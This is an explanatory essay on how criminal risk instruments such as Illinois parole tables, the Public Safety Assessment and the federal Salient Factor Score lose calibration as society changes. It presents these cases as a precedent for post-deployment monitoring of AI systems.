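# Drift in criminal risk instruments as a precedent for monitoring deployed AI systems

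## What is a criminal risk instrument, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A criminal risk instrument is a scoring rule that uses facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. American judges consult these scores when they set bail and pass sentence. Parole boards use them to help decide whom to release early, and probation departments use them to help decide how closely to supervise someone. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, counted at least 66 instruments in American corrections, 47 of them designed for a particular jurisdiction.

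Once an agency adopts an instrument, its scoring rule stays fixed until somebody revises it, while crime, policing, the law and the job market keep changing. An instrument drifts when the facts that go into the score, the outcomes, or the relation between the two change over time in a way that makes the fixed rule less accurate. Illinois began using such scores routinely in 1933, and few other kinds of statistical prediction about people have a record of more than ninety years.

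### From answers to a rate

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a typical modern instrument. Courts use it after an arrest, when a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and a project called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now supports the courts that use it. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, which cover the defendant's age, the current charge, pending charges, earlier convictions, missed court dates and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each answer carries points, which staff total separately for failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Different factors count toward each total, with four for failure to appear and seven for a new arrest. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a flag that is either present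 or absent. A local policy then matches the scores to conditions of release, but the judge still makes the decision.

The points come from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, which researchers searched for the factors that best predicted each outcome, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. A score places a defendant in a group of earlier defendants with similar answers, and the estimate is the share of that group who missed court or had a new arrest. Four states use the PSA statewide, and courts across the country run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Every court uses the same points because APPR's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) forbids users to change the factors, the point values or the scaling rules.

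Other instruments use different questions. Some items are static, such as criminal history, and others are dynamic, meaning they can change, such as drug use. The prediction covers a set period, often one or three years. Desmarais and Singh point out that the forms rarely include anything about services, the justice system or society at large, although these may also affect risk. This matters for drift because a factory can close or the police can change their arrest policy without changing any answer on the form, and so without changing the score.

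The method goes back to a 1928 study by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, which Schuessler (1955) describes in *Parole Prediction*. Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, drawn equally from three Illinois prisons, and sorted the men on 21 items such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates. He calculated the parole violation rate for each category of each item. A man got one point for each of his categories with a rate below the overall rate, so a higher score meant a lower estimated risk. Burgess then grouped the men by score and counted the violators in each group. His published table covers 1,000 men. Of the 68 with 16 points or more, 1.5 per cent violated parole; of the 110 with 11 points, 22.7 per cent; of the 25 with four points or fewer, 76 per cent. A new candidate with 11 points would therefore be given an estimated 22.7 per cent chance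 of violating parole. Schuessler compares the procedure to that of a life insurance statistician, who tabulates past deaths by age and projects the rates forward.

Illinois adopted Burgess's instrument within a few years, and no other state used one until the 1960s, according to Stevenson and Cox (2026) in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. They mainly examine how the instrument drew on the idea of the born criminal, but they also list some of its categories. Burgess sorted men into "social types" that included the hobo and the ne'er-do-well, which shows how closely an instrument can reflect its period.

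### Ranking people, and getting the number right

A score can be accurate in two senses. The first is discrimination, which here means how well the score ranks people from lower to higher risk, not unfair treatment. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher for risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The counts in Burgess's table give an AUC of about 0.79, but this overstates accuracy because his points came from the same records. AUCs are lower in tests on new people. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed validation studies of sentencing instruments and found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the independent studies with more than 500 participants.

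Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. If 100 people each have a stated risk of 10 per cent, about ten of them should have the outcome. Calibration depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the outcome, which can change without changing how the instrument ranks people. In the invented example below, the designers built an instrument on 1,000 people, 40 per cent of whom had a new arrest, and printed the arrest rate for each score group on the form. Some years later, the base rate has halved to 20 per cent.

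| Score group | People, when built | New arrests | Rate printed on the form | People, later | New arrests | Rate that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 40% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| High | 300 | 240 | 80% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The AUC is 0.825 in both periods. The high group still has the highest arrest rate and the low group the lowest, but every probability on the form is now wrong. The form predicts 330 arrests in the later population, but 200 occur.

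Whether this does harm depends on how people use the score. A probation office that wants to find its hundred riskiest clients needs only the ranking. A judge who detains everyone with a stated risk above 30 per cent will lock up the whole medium group, 300 people whose real risk is 20 per cent. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from medicine, comparing two British models of heart disease risk that were tested on two million patients and had almost identical AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 per cent, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

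Researchers who study criminal risk instruments have mostly measured only the ranking. Of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, two reported calibration. Both tested Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending. One found that it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, and the other found 1.3 times as many, though the second study was too small to rule out good calibration. In another review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, 41 of 50 studies reported only the AUC. A researcher who measured only the ranking would find nothing wrong with the invented instrument.

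### Three kinds of shift

Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Here *x* is a person's answers on the form and *y* is the outcome, with *y* = 1 for a new arrest and *y* = 0 for none. P(x) is the mix of answers in the population, P(y) gives the base rate, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a person with given answers, which the instrument is supposed to estimate. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) classify shifts by which of these quantities change.

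In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Suppose the police start ticketing shoplifters instead of booking them into jail. The defendants who still come before the bail judge have longer records on average, but a person with any given record is as likely to miss court as before. González and colleagues give an AI example, a model that sorts tweets about a politician into positive and negative. In 2017 Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters, so the inputs changed, but a tweet that would have counted as positive before still did. A fixed model can still work after this kind of shift if its estimates were right across the whole range of inputs. The danger is that inputs that were rare in the original data later become common.

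In *prior probability shift*, also called label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but people with the outcome have the same mix of recorded characteristics as before, and so do people without it. The invented table shows a criminal-justice example, as might follow a general fall in crime. In both periods, 60 per cent of the people with a new arrest came from the high group and 10 per cent from the low group. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the AI example of diagnosis in a pandemic, when the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease because more patients have it.

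That example already shows that a change in P(y) brings a change in P(y|x) with it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The left side is the odds of the outcome for a person with answers *x*. The first bracket on the right stays constant by assumption. In the table, the second falls from 400/600 to 200/800, so it is multiplied by 0.375, and so are the odds in every score group. (The medium group's odds go from 40/60 to 20/80.) Because everyone's odds change by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. As González and colleagues note, a model therefore cannot in general be well calibrated for both populations. A change in the base rate will make its probabilities wrong even if it was designed carefully.

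In *concept shift*, the relation P(y|x) changes, even if the mix of people does not. The PSA counts a failure to appear only when a defendant misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. If a county's judges stop issuing warrants for a first missed hearing, defendants with the same nine answers will have a lower recorded rate of failure to appear, even though they miss as many hearings as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives a similar example from chest X-rays. After 2020, doctors might label as COVID-19 a pattern of cloudy patches that they would earlier have labelled bacterial pneumonia. In both examples, the change is in how outcomes are labelled, but concept shift can also come from a change in behaviour. If the county instead started sending text message reminders and they worked, the recorded rate would also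 fall, and nobody could tell from the figures alone which change was the cause.

Real populations seldom undergo only one kind of shift at a time, and González and colleagues concede that the constant P(x|y) assumed in prior probability shift is hard to verify in practice. The distinction is still useful because a pure change in the base rate changes everyone's odds by the same factor, whereas concept shift can affect one group and not another, and so make the ranking less accurate too. An agency can detect a change in P(x) immediately by tallying its forms, but it can detect a change in P(y) or P(y|x) only once the outcomes are known, perhaps three years later. Those outcomes come from police and court records that the score may itself have influenced.

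### Testing, adjusting and rebuilding

*Revalidation* means testing an instrument already in use against recent outcomes, without changing the instrument. Analysts compare the scores of a recent group of defendants or parolees with their outcomes and report an AUC. Careful analysts also report predicted and observed rates. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for assessing calibration precisely, so a small county could need many years to accumulate enough violent arrests among people awaiting trial.

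*Recalibration* adjusts the predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes and leaves the items and points unchanged. For the invented instrument, multiplying all the odds by 0.375 gives the correct risks of 4, 20 and 60 per cent. The equivalent in a regression model is changing the intercept, the constant that raises or lowers everybody's risk together. Changing the intercept is not always enough. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that gave patients in Innsbruck risks that were too high overall and also too extreme, and the remedy was to re-estimate the weight of every predictor.

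That is already a partial *rebuilding*. In a full one, researchers go back to the data, choose the items afresh, assign new points and compute new rates. Illinois had done all of this by 1955. According to Schuessler, Michael Hakeem tested the state's 1938 table on later parolees, Lloyd Ohlin devised a yearly adjustment of its rates, and the prison adopted a new 12-item table. A county that uses the PSA can revalidate it and rewrite the local policy that links scores to conditions of release, but it may not change the points. By contrast, the American surgeons' society whose risk models are standard in heart surgery re-estimates them periodically, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

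### From the bail form to general-purpose AI

For AI systems the wider term is post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system's behaviour and effects after it has entered use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts as monitoring any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how it serves the people who interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. Revalidating a risk instrument belongs in the first category. The European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines monitoring as providers collecting and reviewing experience with their systems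 in order to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

A general-purpose AI system, such as an assistant built on a large language model, performs many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for models and systems "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes systems that people can adapt to such a range of tasks and excludes narrow ones, such as self-driving cars. A bail form is very narrow by that standard. Its *x* is nine answers, its *y* is an event in a court file, and the same answers always produce the same score. An assistant takes almost any text as its *x*, has no single *y* against which to compute an AUC, and may respond differently to the same input at different times. Rao and colleagues give this variation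 as one reason to measure systems after release as well as before.

Even so, risk instruments and AI systems are both deployed because of how they did in tests on earlier data, and both are then used with people and in conditions that those tests did not cover. What can we learn from a simple predictor with decades of use about newer and far more complex systems?

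## How did parole researchers deal with drift before computers?

Illinois, the first state to use parole scores, had to work out what to do when they went out of date. Lloyd Ohlin, a research sociologist at the state's Division of Correction, set out the problem and a remedy in his manual *Selection for Parole* (Russell Sage Foundation, 1951). A "sociologist-actuary" at each main prison interviewed every man due for a parole hearing, scored him, and told the board what share of earlier parolees with that score had violated parole. A parolee counted as a violator if the authorities had issued a warrant against him for a new crime or for serious or repeated breaches of the parole rules.

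Ohlin had records of 17,097 paroles from two divisions of the state prison system between 1925 and 1945, stored on punched cards that machines could sort and count. Scoring and tabulating a large sample took several months by hand, but a machine could process 5,000 cases in less than a day. That speed made it practical to redo the table every year.

### Too many predicted violations

The violation rate in these records fell steadily, from 57 per cent in 1926 to 26 per cent in 1943. It averaged 44 per cent for 1925–35 and 29 per cent for 1936–44. A table built on the earlier years would therefore predict about 440 violations for every 1,000 typical parolees in the later years, but only about 290 occurred.

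Schuessler reviews two tests of the state's 1938 table that found errors in this direction. Michael Hakeem compared the table with the records of 1,108 parolees from 1939 and 1940 and found violation rates about 13 per cent below the predicted ones on average. Ohlin then checked 8,013 consecutive parolees from 1936 to 1944 and also found rates well below the predictions. Schuessler concluded that the table described past cases but did not predict future ones.

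An error of this size could change decisions. Ohlin advised boards to treat the violation rate for a man's score group as a kind of traffic signal, and to take special care with any group whose rate was above 50 per cent. In the table that Illinois had just adopted, built on 4,941 parolees of the early 1940s, only the two worst groups were above that line, and they held 207 men. If the table had overstated every rate by half, roughly as the old averages would have done, two more groups would have crossed the line, adding another 1,387 men. The board would have been warned about more than a quarter of the parolees, although most of those men completed parole without a violation.

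According to Ohlin, nearly all the predicted rates went down "in like proportion", so the ranking of the score groups held but the rates themselves became inaccurate, much as in the invented table in the previous section. The match is not exact, because a pure change in the base rate would not cut every group's rate by the same proportion. With such a change, a fall from 44 to 29 per cent overall would take a group at 70 per cent down to about 55, whereas an equal proportional cut would take it to 46. The manual gives no score-group rates for the two periods, so it is hard to say which description fits better at the top of the scale.

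Individual items were less steady than the total score. The violation rate of men with three or more earlier felony convictions fell by as much as 55 per cent from one period to another, while the rates of men with little or no record changed least. Ohlin concluded that a board could not rely on a criminal record to the same extent in every period. The total score was presumably steadier because it combined a dozen items, so a change in one could offset a change in another.

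Ohlin attributed the fall in the rate to changing conditions on parole, better supervision and better selection, and cited a 1937 study by Burgess that credited the prediction reports with part of the improvement in selection. Selecting men by score can explain only part of the fall. If the board had simply released more men with good scores, the overall rate would have dropped, but the rate within each score group would have stayed the same. The rates within the groups also fell, so something else contributed, whether more jobs, closer supervision, or a board that picked better risks on grounds the form did not record.

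The meaning of a violation was also changing, which a single violation rate hid. In tables from the 1920s and early 1930s, new crimes outnumbered rule breaches among the worst risks. By the 1940s, rule breaches outnumbered new crimes in every score group, which Ohlin attributed to authorities taking them more seriously.

### The parole-period ratio

Ohlin guarded against drift partly through his choice of items. He tested 27 factors and kept 12. A category such as "very active" family interest counted towards the score only if its violation rate differed clearly from the average and stayed on the same side of it over several periods. Each man gained a point for every favourable category and lost one for every unfavourable one. Ohlin had tried more complicated weights but found that they added little and that the simple sum gave more stable results.

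Stable items can preserve the ranking even when the overall rate changes, but the predicted rates will then be wrong. Illinois had dealt with this by periodically doing a new study and printing a new table. But parole lasted three years on average and up to five for many men, so a table built only on completed paroles described men released about five years earlier. Machine-learning engineers call this wait for outcomes label delay.

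Ohlin noticed a regularity that offered a way round it. Within each score group, the ratio of all violations during parole to violations in the first year changed very slowly from one year's parolees to the next. An analyst who knew this ratio could estimate the final total after one year. The yearly adjustment goes as follows:

1. Take the years in which every parole has ended. For each score group, divide the violations over the whole parole period by the violations in the first year. This is the parole-period ratio.
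2. For each score group in the full sample, including men released as recently as a year before those now up for parole, count the first-year violations.
3. Multiply that count by the group's ratio and divide by the number of men in the group. The result is the new rate for the table.
4. A year later, drop the oldest year of paroles, add the newest year with known first-year outcomes, and do the calculation again.
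5. Check that each item still separates violators from other parolees, using the completed cases.

Suppose the completed paroles in one score group had 100 violations in the first year and 180 in all, a ratio of 1.8. Of 400 more recent parolees in the same group, 40 have violated in their first year. The estimate for their whole parole period is 40 × 1.8 = 72 violations, or 18 per cent.

This is recalibration in the previous section's terms, since the items and points stay the same. It is also more flexible than changing an intercept, because each score group gets its own correction. If conditions improved only for low-risk men, the new table would show it. The analyst can use the check on items to see when recalibration is no longer enough and the score needs rebuilding. Ohlin thought the ratio could also give an early reading on single items, but the numbers would often be so small that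 a trend might take several annual checks to become clear.

In Ohlin's trials, the estimated rates for the score groups differed from the final ones by an average of 2 per cent, which chance could easily explain. This is encouraging because his records covered the Depression and the war, and the ratio had to stay stable while the level of violations roughly halved. Still, Ohlin was testing his own method, and he reported only the average error, not how much it varied between groups or years.

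Estimates for small groups are unreliable. Even with the 400 men in the example, chance could easily move the 40 first-year violations anywhere between about 28 and 52, and the estimate would then range from 13 to 23 per cent. The worst-risk group in the new Illinois table had a violation rate of 75 per cent but contained only 16 men. Ohlin recommended merging groups at the ends of the scale where necessary, and he wanted at least 1,000 cases for any table. A state that released 1,000 men a year would need two or three completed years to get reliable ratios.

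Schuessler also objected that an up-to-date table may still be no better than a single forecast for everybody. The counts in Ohlin's manual support this, at least for yes-or-no predictions. Predicting success for all 4,941 parolees produces 1,392 errors. Using the table to predict failure only for the two groups with violation rates above 50 per cent produces 1,363, which is 2 per cent fewer. The table did rank people usefully, with an AUC of about 0.68 on the cases used to build it and violation rates that ranged from 3 to 75 per cent across groups. Recalibration could correct those rates but could not make the items more informative.

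### When violations come sooner or later

The ratio always comes from men released years ago, because only their paroles have ended. If later parolees violate at a different point in their parole, the estimate will be wrong even though every count is correct. Here are some invented outcomes for the same 400 men, with the ratio on file kept at 1.8.

| What changes | First-year violations | Estimated total | Actual total |
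|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 72 (18%) | 72 (18%) |
| Officers catch violations sooner | 60 | 108 (27%) | 72 (18%) |
| Officers wait longer before asking for warrants | 24 | 43 (11%) | 72 (18%) |
| A recession begins after the first year | 40 | 72 (18%) | 120 (30%) |

When officers catch violations sooner, the analyst sees 60 first-year violations instead of 40 and raises the predicted rate by half, although no more men will fail than before. The analyst cannot tell from first-year figures alone whether people are violating more often or just earlier. In the recession case, the first year looks normal. Either way, the full error appears only when the paroles have ended, perhaps four years later, and by then the board has used the wrong table for several years.

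An office could get some warning sooner by comparing the number of violations in the second year after release with the usual number. The form for tabulating results in Ohlin's manual would not have helped much, because it only separates outcomes within a year of release from later ones. Illinois had some reason to watch the timing of violations, because if officers were taking rule breaches more seriously, they might well have been acting on them earlier.

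The ratio is still a reasonable idea despite these problems. The Illinois figures suggest that a year-old table that is slightly wrong about timing will often be better than a five-year-old table that is wrong about the level. Modern methods for delayed labels also rely on some stable link between early and late outcomes. The ratio method needs someone to keep checking that link routinely as each year's paroles are completed.

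### Did Illinois keep it going?

Ohlin wanted a prediction office run by someone trained in sociology, criminology and statistics, either inside the prison classification service or directly under the parole board. Staff would punch a card for each man at release and punch it again when his outcome was final. If prisoners did the clerical work, they would need close supervision, because other prisoners might press them to alter the reports. Ohlin also argued that occasional special studies could not replace continuous research by the people who ran the system.

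In 1951, however, the annual adjustment was still a plan, and the card system to support it was "now being instituted". Four years later, Schuessler wrote that Illinois was still the only state set up to collect such data and use them continuously in parole selection. He described Ohlin's method and its results on the 1925–44 records, but no later adjustment. Peter Lejins (1962), introducing the subject in the journal *Crime & Delinquency*, listed the need for continual adjustment of the tables among the issues researchers had raised.

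Illinois used Burgess's instrument for decades, according to Stevenson and Cox, but the published record does not show whether anyone ever made the yearly adjustment. The adjustment would have lost most of its purpose in 1978, when an amendment to Illinois law essentially abolished parole, as Prison Legal News reports. The ratio is best treated as a method that worked on past records, since nobody has shown that an agency managed to run it year after year.

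### A federal score that held up

The federal parole authority has a much better record of repeated testing. The United States Parole Commission developed the Salient Factor Score in the 1970s to help decide when to release federal prisoners. *Assessment and Validation of Connecticut's Salient Factor Score* (Ratansi and Cox, 2007) lists its items: earlier convictions, earlier prison terms of more than 30 days, age at the time of the offence, time since last in custody, whether the person was on probation, on parole or an escapee at the time of the offence, and heroin dependence. A higher total means a lower risk. Most of these items come straight from a criminal record, unlike the Illinois items, which included a psychiatrist's prognosis and a judgment of the man's "social type".

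Researchers built the score from data on 2,483 prisoners released in 1970. They tested it first on people released in 1971 and 1972, and later on 1,260 people released in 1976. The Commission revised the score three times, and the third revision came into use in August 1981. Researchers tested that version on large samples of people released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987, using FBI arrest records to follow each person for three years. It kept its predictive accuracy across all three samples and still separated prisoners into groups with different risks.

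The score's ranking of people had certainly stayed stable. The 1987 sample gives the strongest evidence, because those people left prison after the Commission had settled on the 1981 version. Hoffman and Beck (1985) tested the score differently in *Recidivism Among Released Federal Prisoners*. Researchers had originally built it to predict, over two years, any new commitment of 60 days or more or a return to prison for violating parole. Hoffman and Beck followed people for five years and counted only new prison sentences of more than a year, and the score still had predictive power. The same facts that predicted early trouble therefore also predicted serious trouble later. Ohlin's ratio requires more than this, because estimating the final rate from an early outcome requires a fixed relation between the two totals, while ranking people only requires that the early outcome put them in roughly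 the same order as the late one.

Ranking does not always last even this long. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built a table on 5,683 federal prisoners released over twelve months and tried it on 2,838 released in the next six. Schuessler reports that the violation rates in the second group followed no regular pattern and might have been due to chance. Sanders published in 1935, when the second group had been out for eighteen months at most, so incomplete outcomes may explain part of the failure. His result suggests that other scores built on federal records might not have done as well as the Salient Factor Score.

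Some evidence suggests that the rates were stable too. In the 1976 test, the share of people in each score group with no new arrest and no parole violation warrant was about the same as in the earlier samples. But this comparison covers only six years, and the 1976 sample came from selected cities, included a group that was not chosen at random, and was followed for one year. The score still separated risk groups in 1987, but that does not show whether the rate in each group was the same as in 1970.

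The revisions do not look like repairs for drift. They mostly cut the number of items, made scoring more consistent and removed questions about things other than criminal history. The 1981 version also worked as well on the 1970–72 releases as on later ones, so the link between its items and reoffending seems to have been fairly steady all along. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes a similar narrowing across American criminal law during the twentieth century, from family and neighbourhood background towards earlier offences. Criminal history may be a more durable kind of predictor, but the violation rate of Ohlin's repeat offenders could fall by more than half from one period to another, which is a good reason for caution. The federal tests also covered seventeen years that included nothing like the Depression and the war, and they did not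 compare successive generations as researchers later did in Chicago.

Connecticut's parole board, by comparison, relied on outside researchers. The board began using its own version of the score in 1998, after a study of people released in 1991, and added an item on violence a year later. Ratansi and Cox, working under contract at a state university, tested the score on 2,539 people released in 2000. The share who were arrested again and sentenced to more than a year in prison rose from 23 per cent in the best risk group to 43, 58 and 68 per cent in the others. Their counts give an AUC of about 0.65. They judged the score's predictive power "moderately low" but similar to what its designer had found in the 1991 sample. Here too, the ranking lasted, but the comparison over time covered only ranking, not the rates in each risk group.

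They also found problems with individual items that a total score can hide. One of the five items, earlier prison terms of more than a year, predicted none of the outcomes they tested, but drift may not be the reason, because the item overlapped heavily with another. The violence item had a clearer problem, because after the board adopted it, a new law made violent offenders serve 85 per cent of their sentences before release. Ratansi and Cox thought this left the item with almost no purpose in a parole decision. They reported in October 2007, nine years after the board had started using the score.

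A score can therefore keep ranking people correctly even if the agency has no research unit of its own, but such a unit can provide regular evidence about the score soon enough to act on. Federal parole officials took an early interest in this kind of evidence. In the 1970s, the Justice Department funded the Parole Decision-Making Project, which worked with the federal parole board on ways for boards to make more use of experience in their decisions. Peter Hoffman, who did research for the Commission, then tested the score repeatedly and could compare one group of releases with the next. The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who built the score also judged it. The federal government had a better record than Illinois of going back to check its score, although Illinois had a better method for keeping the probabilities right.

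## How far off do predictions become when society changes?

Researchers in Chicago have measured how far a prediction can go wrong from one generation to the next. The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of the city's children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Interviewers visited their homes and recorded details of each child, family and neighbourhood. Researchers later matched 1,057 of them to Illinois arrest records for 1995 to 2020. The older of these participants were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger between 1994 and 1996. The older generation came of age in a more violent city with much more aggressive drug policing.

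In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) found that the older generation averaged 1.16 arrests between the ages of 17 and 24, compared with 0.61 for the younger generation. They also grouped people by their pattern of arrests over time. About 88 per cent of the younger generation belonged to a group with almost no arrests, compared with 74 per cent of the older one. This gap grew to 16 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for sex, race, immigrant background, self-control and whether the family had received welfare, so those factors did not explain it. After the same adjustment, growing up on welfare lowered a person's chance of being in the low-arrest group by 7 percentage points.

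A form that records a person's age misses this difference, because someone aged 20 in 2001 and someone aged 20 in 2015 give the same answer. Neil and colleagues warned that an algorithm trained on people born only ten years earlier might misjudge the next generation's risk.

### The same model on a later generation

Montana, Nagin and colleagues tested that warning in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023). They trained models on the older generation to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models unchanged to the younger generation. They called a systematic gap between the predictions and the younger generation's actual arrests *cohort bias*, where a cohort is a group of people born around the same time.

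They focused on two models. The small one was an ordinary logistic regression on six background factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's main caregiver. The large one used 35 factors, adding others such as aggression, parents' education and neighbourhood crime. It also used lasso, which shrinks the weights to keep the model from fitting noise.

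| Model | AUC, older generation | AUC, younger generation | Calibration slope, older | Calibration slope, younger | Overprediction for the younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 89% |
| Large | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 56% |

The calibration slope is the slope of the best straight line through zero on a plot of actual arrests against predicted probabilities. With perfect calibration the slope is 1. A slope of 0.53 means that the actual risk is about 0.53 times the predicted risk, so people with a predicted risk of 40 per cent have an actual risk of about 21 per cent. The predicted risk is therefore 1/0.53 = 1.89 times the actual risk, or 89 per cent too high. For the large model, the predicted risk is 1/0.64 = 1.56 times the actual risk.

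These percentages are averages, and people with high predicted risks count for more in them. For predictions *p* and outcomes *y*, the slope of a line through zero is the sum of *p* × *y* divided by the sum of *p*². For the invented instrument in the opening section, this gives a slope of 0.67 in the later period, or overprediction of 48 per cent. Yet that form predicted 65 per cent too many arrests in total, and it put the risk of the low group at two and a half times the true figure. A single slope can hide a good deal of variation. (Statisticians often use "calibration slope" for a different quantity, which they fit to the log-odds and which shows whether predictions are too extreme.)

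Almost any model does a little worse on new people than on the people it learned from, so social change may not explain the whole fall in AUC. But overfitting tends to make high predictions too high and low ones too low, and a regression on six factors could hardly overfit enough to produce errors this large. Montana and colleagues got similar results with ridge regression, another shrinkage method, and with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

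Within the older generation, the large model's 29 extra factors raised the AUC by only 0.004, so a designer might reasonably have dropped them. On the younger generation, the large model's advantage was 0.043. Its extra factors or its shrunken weights made it more durable, but a test on the older generation, which supplied the training data, would not have shown this.

### Who counts as high risk

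The researchers also tested whether an old model picks out the same people as an up-to-date one. They trained new models on the younger generation, ranked its members with both the old and the new models, and compared the riskiest quarter on each list. Across eight comparisons, the lists shared an average of 53 per cent of their members, ranging from 44 to 64 per cent. Two random lists would share about 25 per cent. If a city had offered a prevention programme to the riskiest quarter, nearly half the places would have gone to different people depending on which generation the model was trained on.

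This is consistent with the large model's AUC, which barely fell, because two rankings can match the outcomes about equally well while disagreeing about many individuals. With an AUC near 0.7, they can disagree substantially.

Montana and colleagues attributed the low overlap to cohort bias, because different methods trained on the older generation agreed much better, with overlaps of 65 to 98 per cent. That comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because those models were all trained on data from the same people, whereas the old and fresh models were trained on data from different people. Models trained on two fairly small samples from a single generation would also produce somewhat different rankings, so some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, and the evidence for overprediction is stronger.

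### Why lowering every score is not enough

If only the base rate had changed, a new intercept would have corrected the old model. Montana and colleagues fitted the small model separately to each generation to check whether the weights had changed too. The table shows some of these weights, which add to or subtract from a person's log-odds of arrest. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true weight had stayed the same.

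| Factor | Weight, older generation | Weight, younger generation | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.097 | 0.453 | 0.002 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |

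The intercept fell by 0.926, which on its own would multiply everyone's odds by about 0.40, close to the factor of 0.375 in the invented example. The weights for sex and self-control hardly changed. If every factor had behaved like them, changing the intercept would have been enough to correct the old model. But the old model lowers the estimated risk of a person with a first-generation immigrant caregiver, while the fresh one raises it, and lowering everybody's score would not reverse that adjustment. The city had therefore undergone concept shift as well as a fall in the base rate. In Ohlin's Illinois data, by contrast, the violation rates of the score groups had fallen in roughly equal proportion, although the rates for single items moved unevenly.

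The evidence that the weights changed is fairly convincing. Of the ten factors in the full table besides the intercept, three differ at the 1 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce about one such difference in every ten tables. But two of the three are not independent, because both compare a type of caregiver with married ones, and Montana and colleagues note that which weights shift depends on the other factors in the model. The table is therefore a poor basis for a theory about immigrant families.

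The weights do not show how much of the error a new intercept would remove. But the large model's AUC fell by only 0.018, so most of its error was probably in the overall level of predicted risk, which a new intercept can fix. An agency that made this easy correction would predict risk much more accurately than one that did nothing, though it would still overestimate the risk for some kinds of people and underestimate it for others.

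*Marked by Time* (2026), Sampson's book based on the Chicago project, reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Sampson concludes that the meaning of self-control, in terms of outcomes such as arrest, had changed. The weights in the table support a narrower reading, that the arrest rate fell at every level of self-control, while self-control separated people by their risk of arrest about equally well in both generations.

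In an essay in the policy journal Vital City, Sampson reports that arrests fell most steeply among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. That would fit the drop in the weight for family poverty, although the evidence for that drop is weaker. If the drop is real, an old model that adds risk for poverty overstates risk most for poor people.

### What did not remove the error

Risk instruments in use rely heavily on criminal history, which the two main models left out. Montana and colleagues therefore added a factor for any arrest at age 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 for the small model and 0.74 for the large one, which still meant overprediction of 67 and 35 per cent. Using juvenile arrests, or using arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests from 22 to 24, gave similar results. Adding criminal history reduced overprediction but did not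 come close to eliminating it. The reduction is consistent with the long life of the federal Salient Factor Score.

The error also persisted among people with very low self-control and among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, so large falls in arrests among low-risk people do not fully explain it. It appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups compared, with slopes from 0.45 to 0.60 for the small model. A check for racial bias that used only one generation would not have found it.

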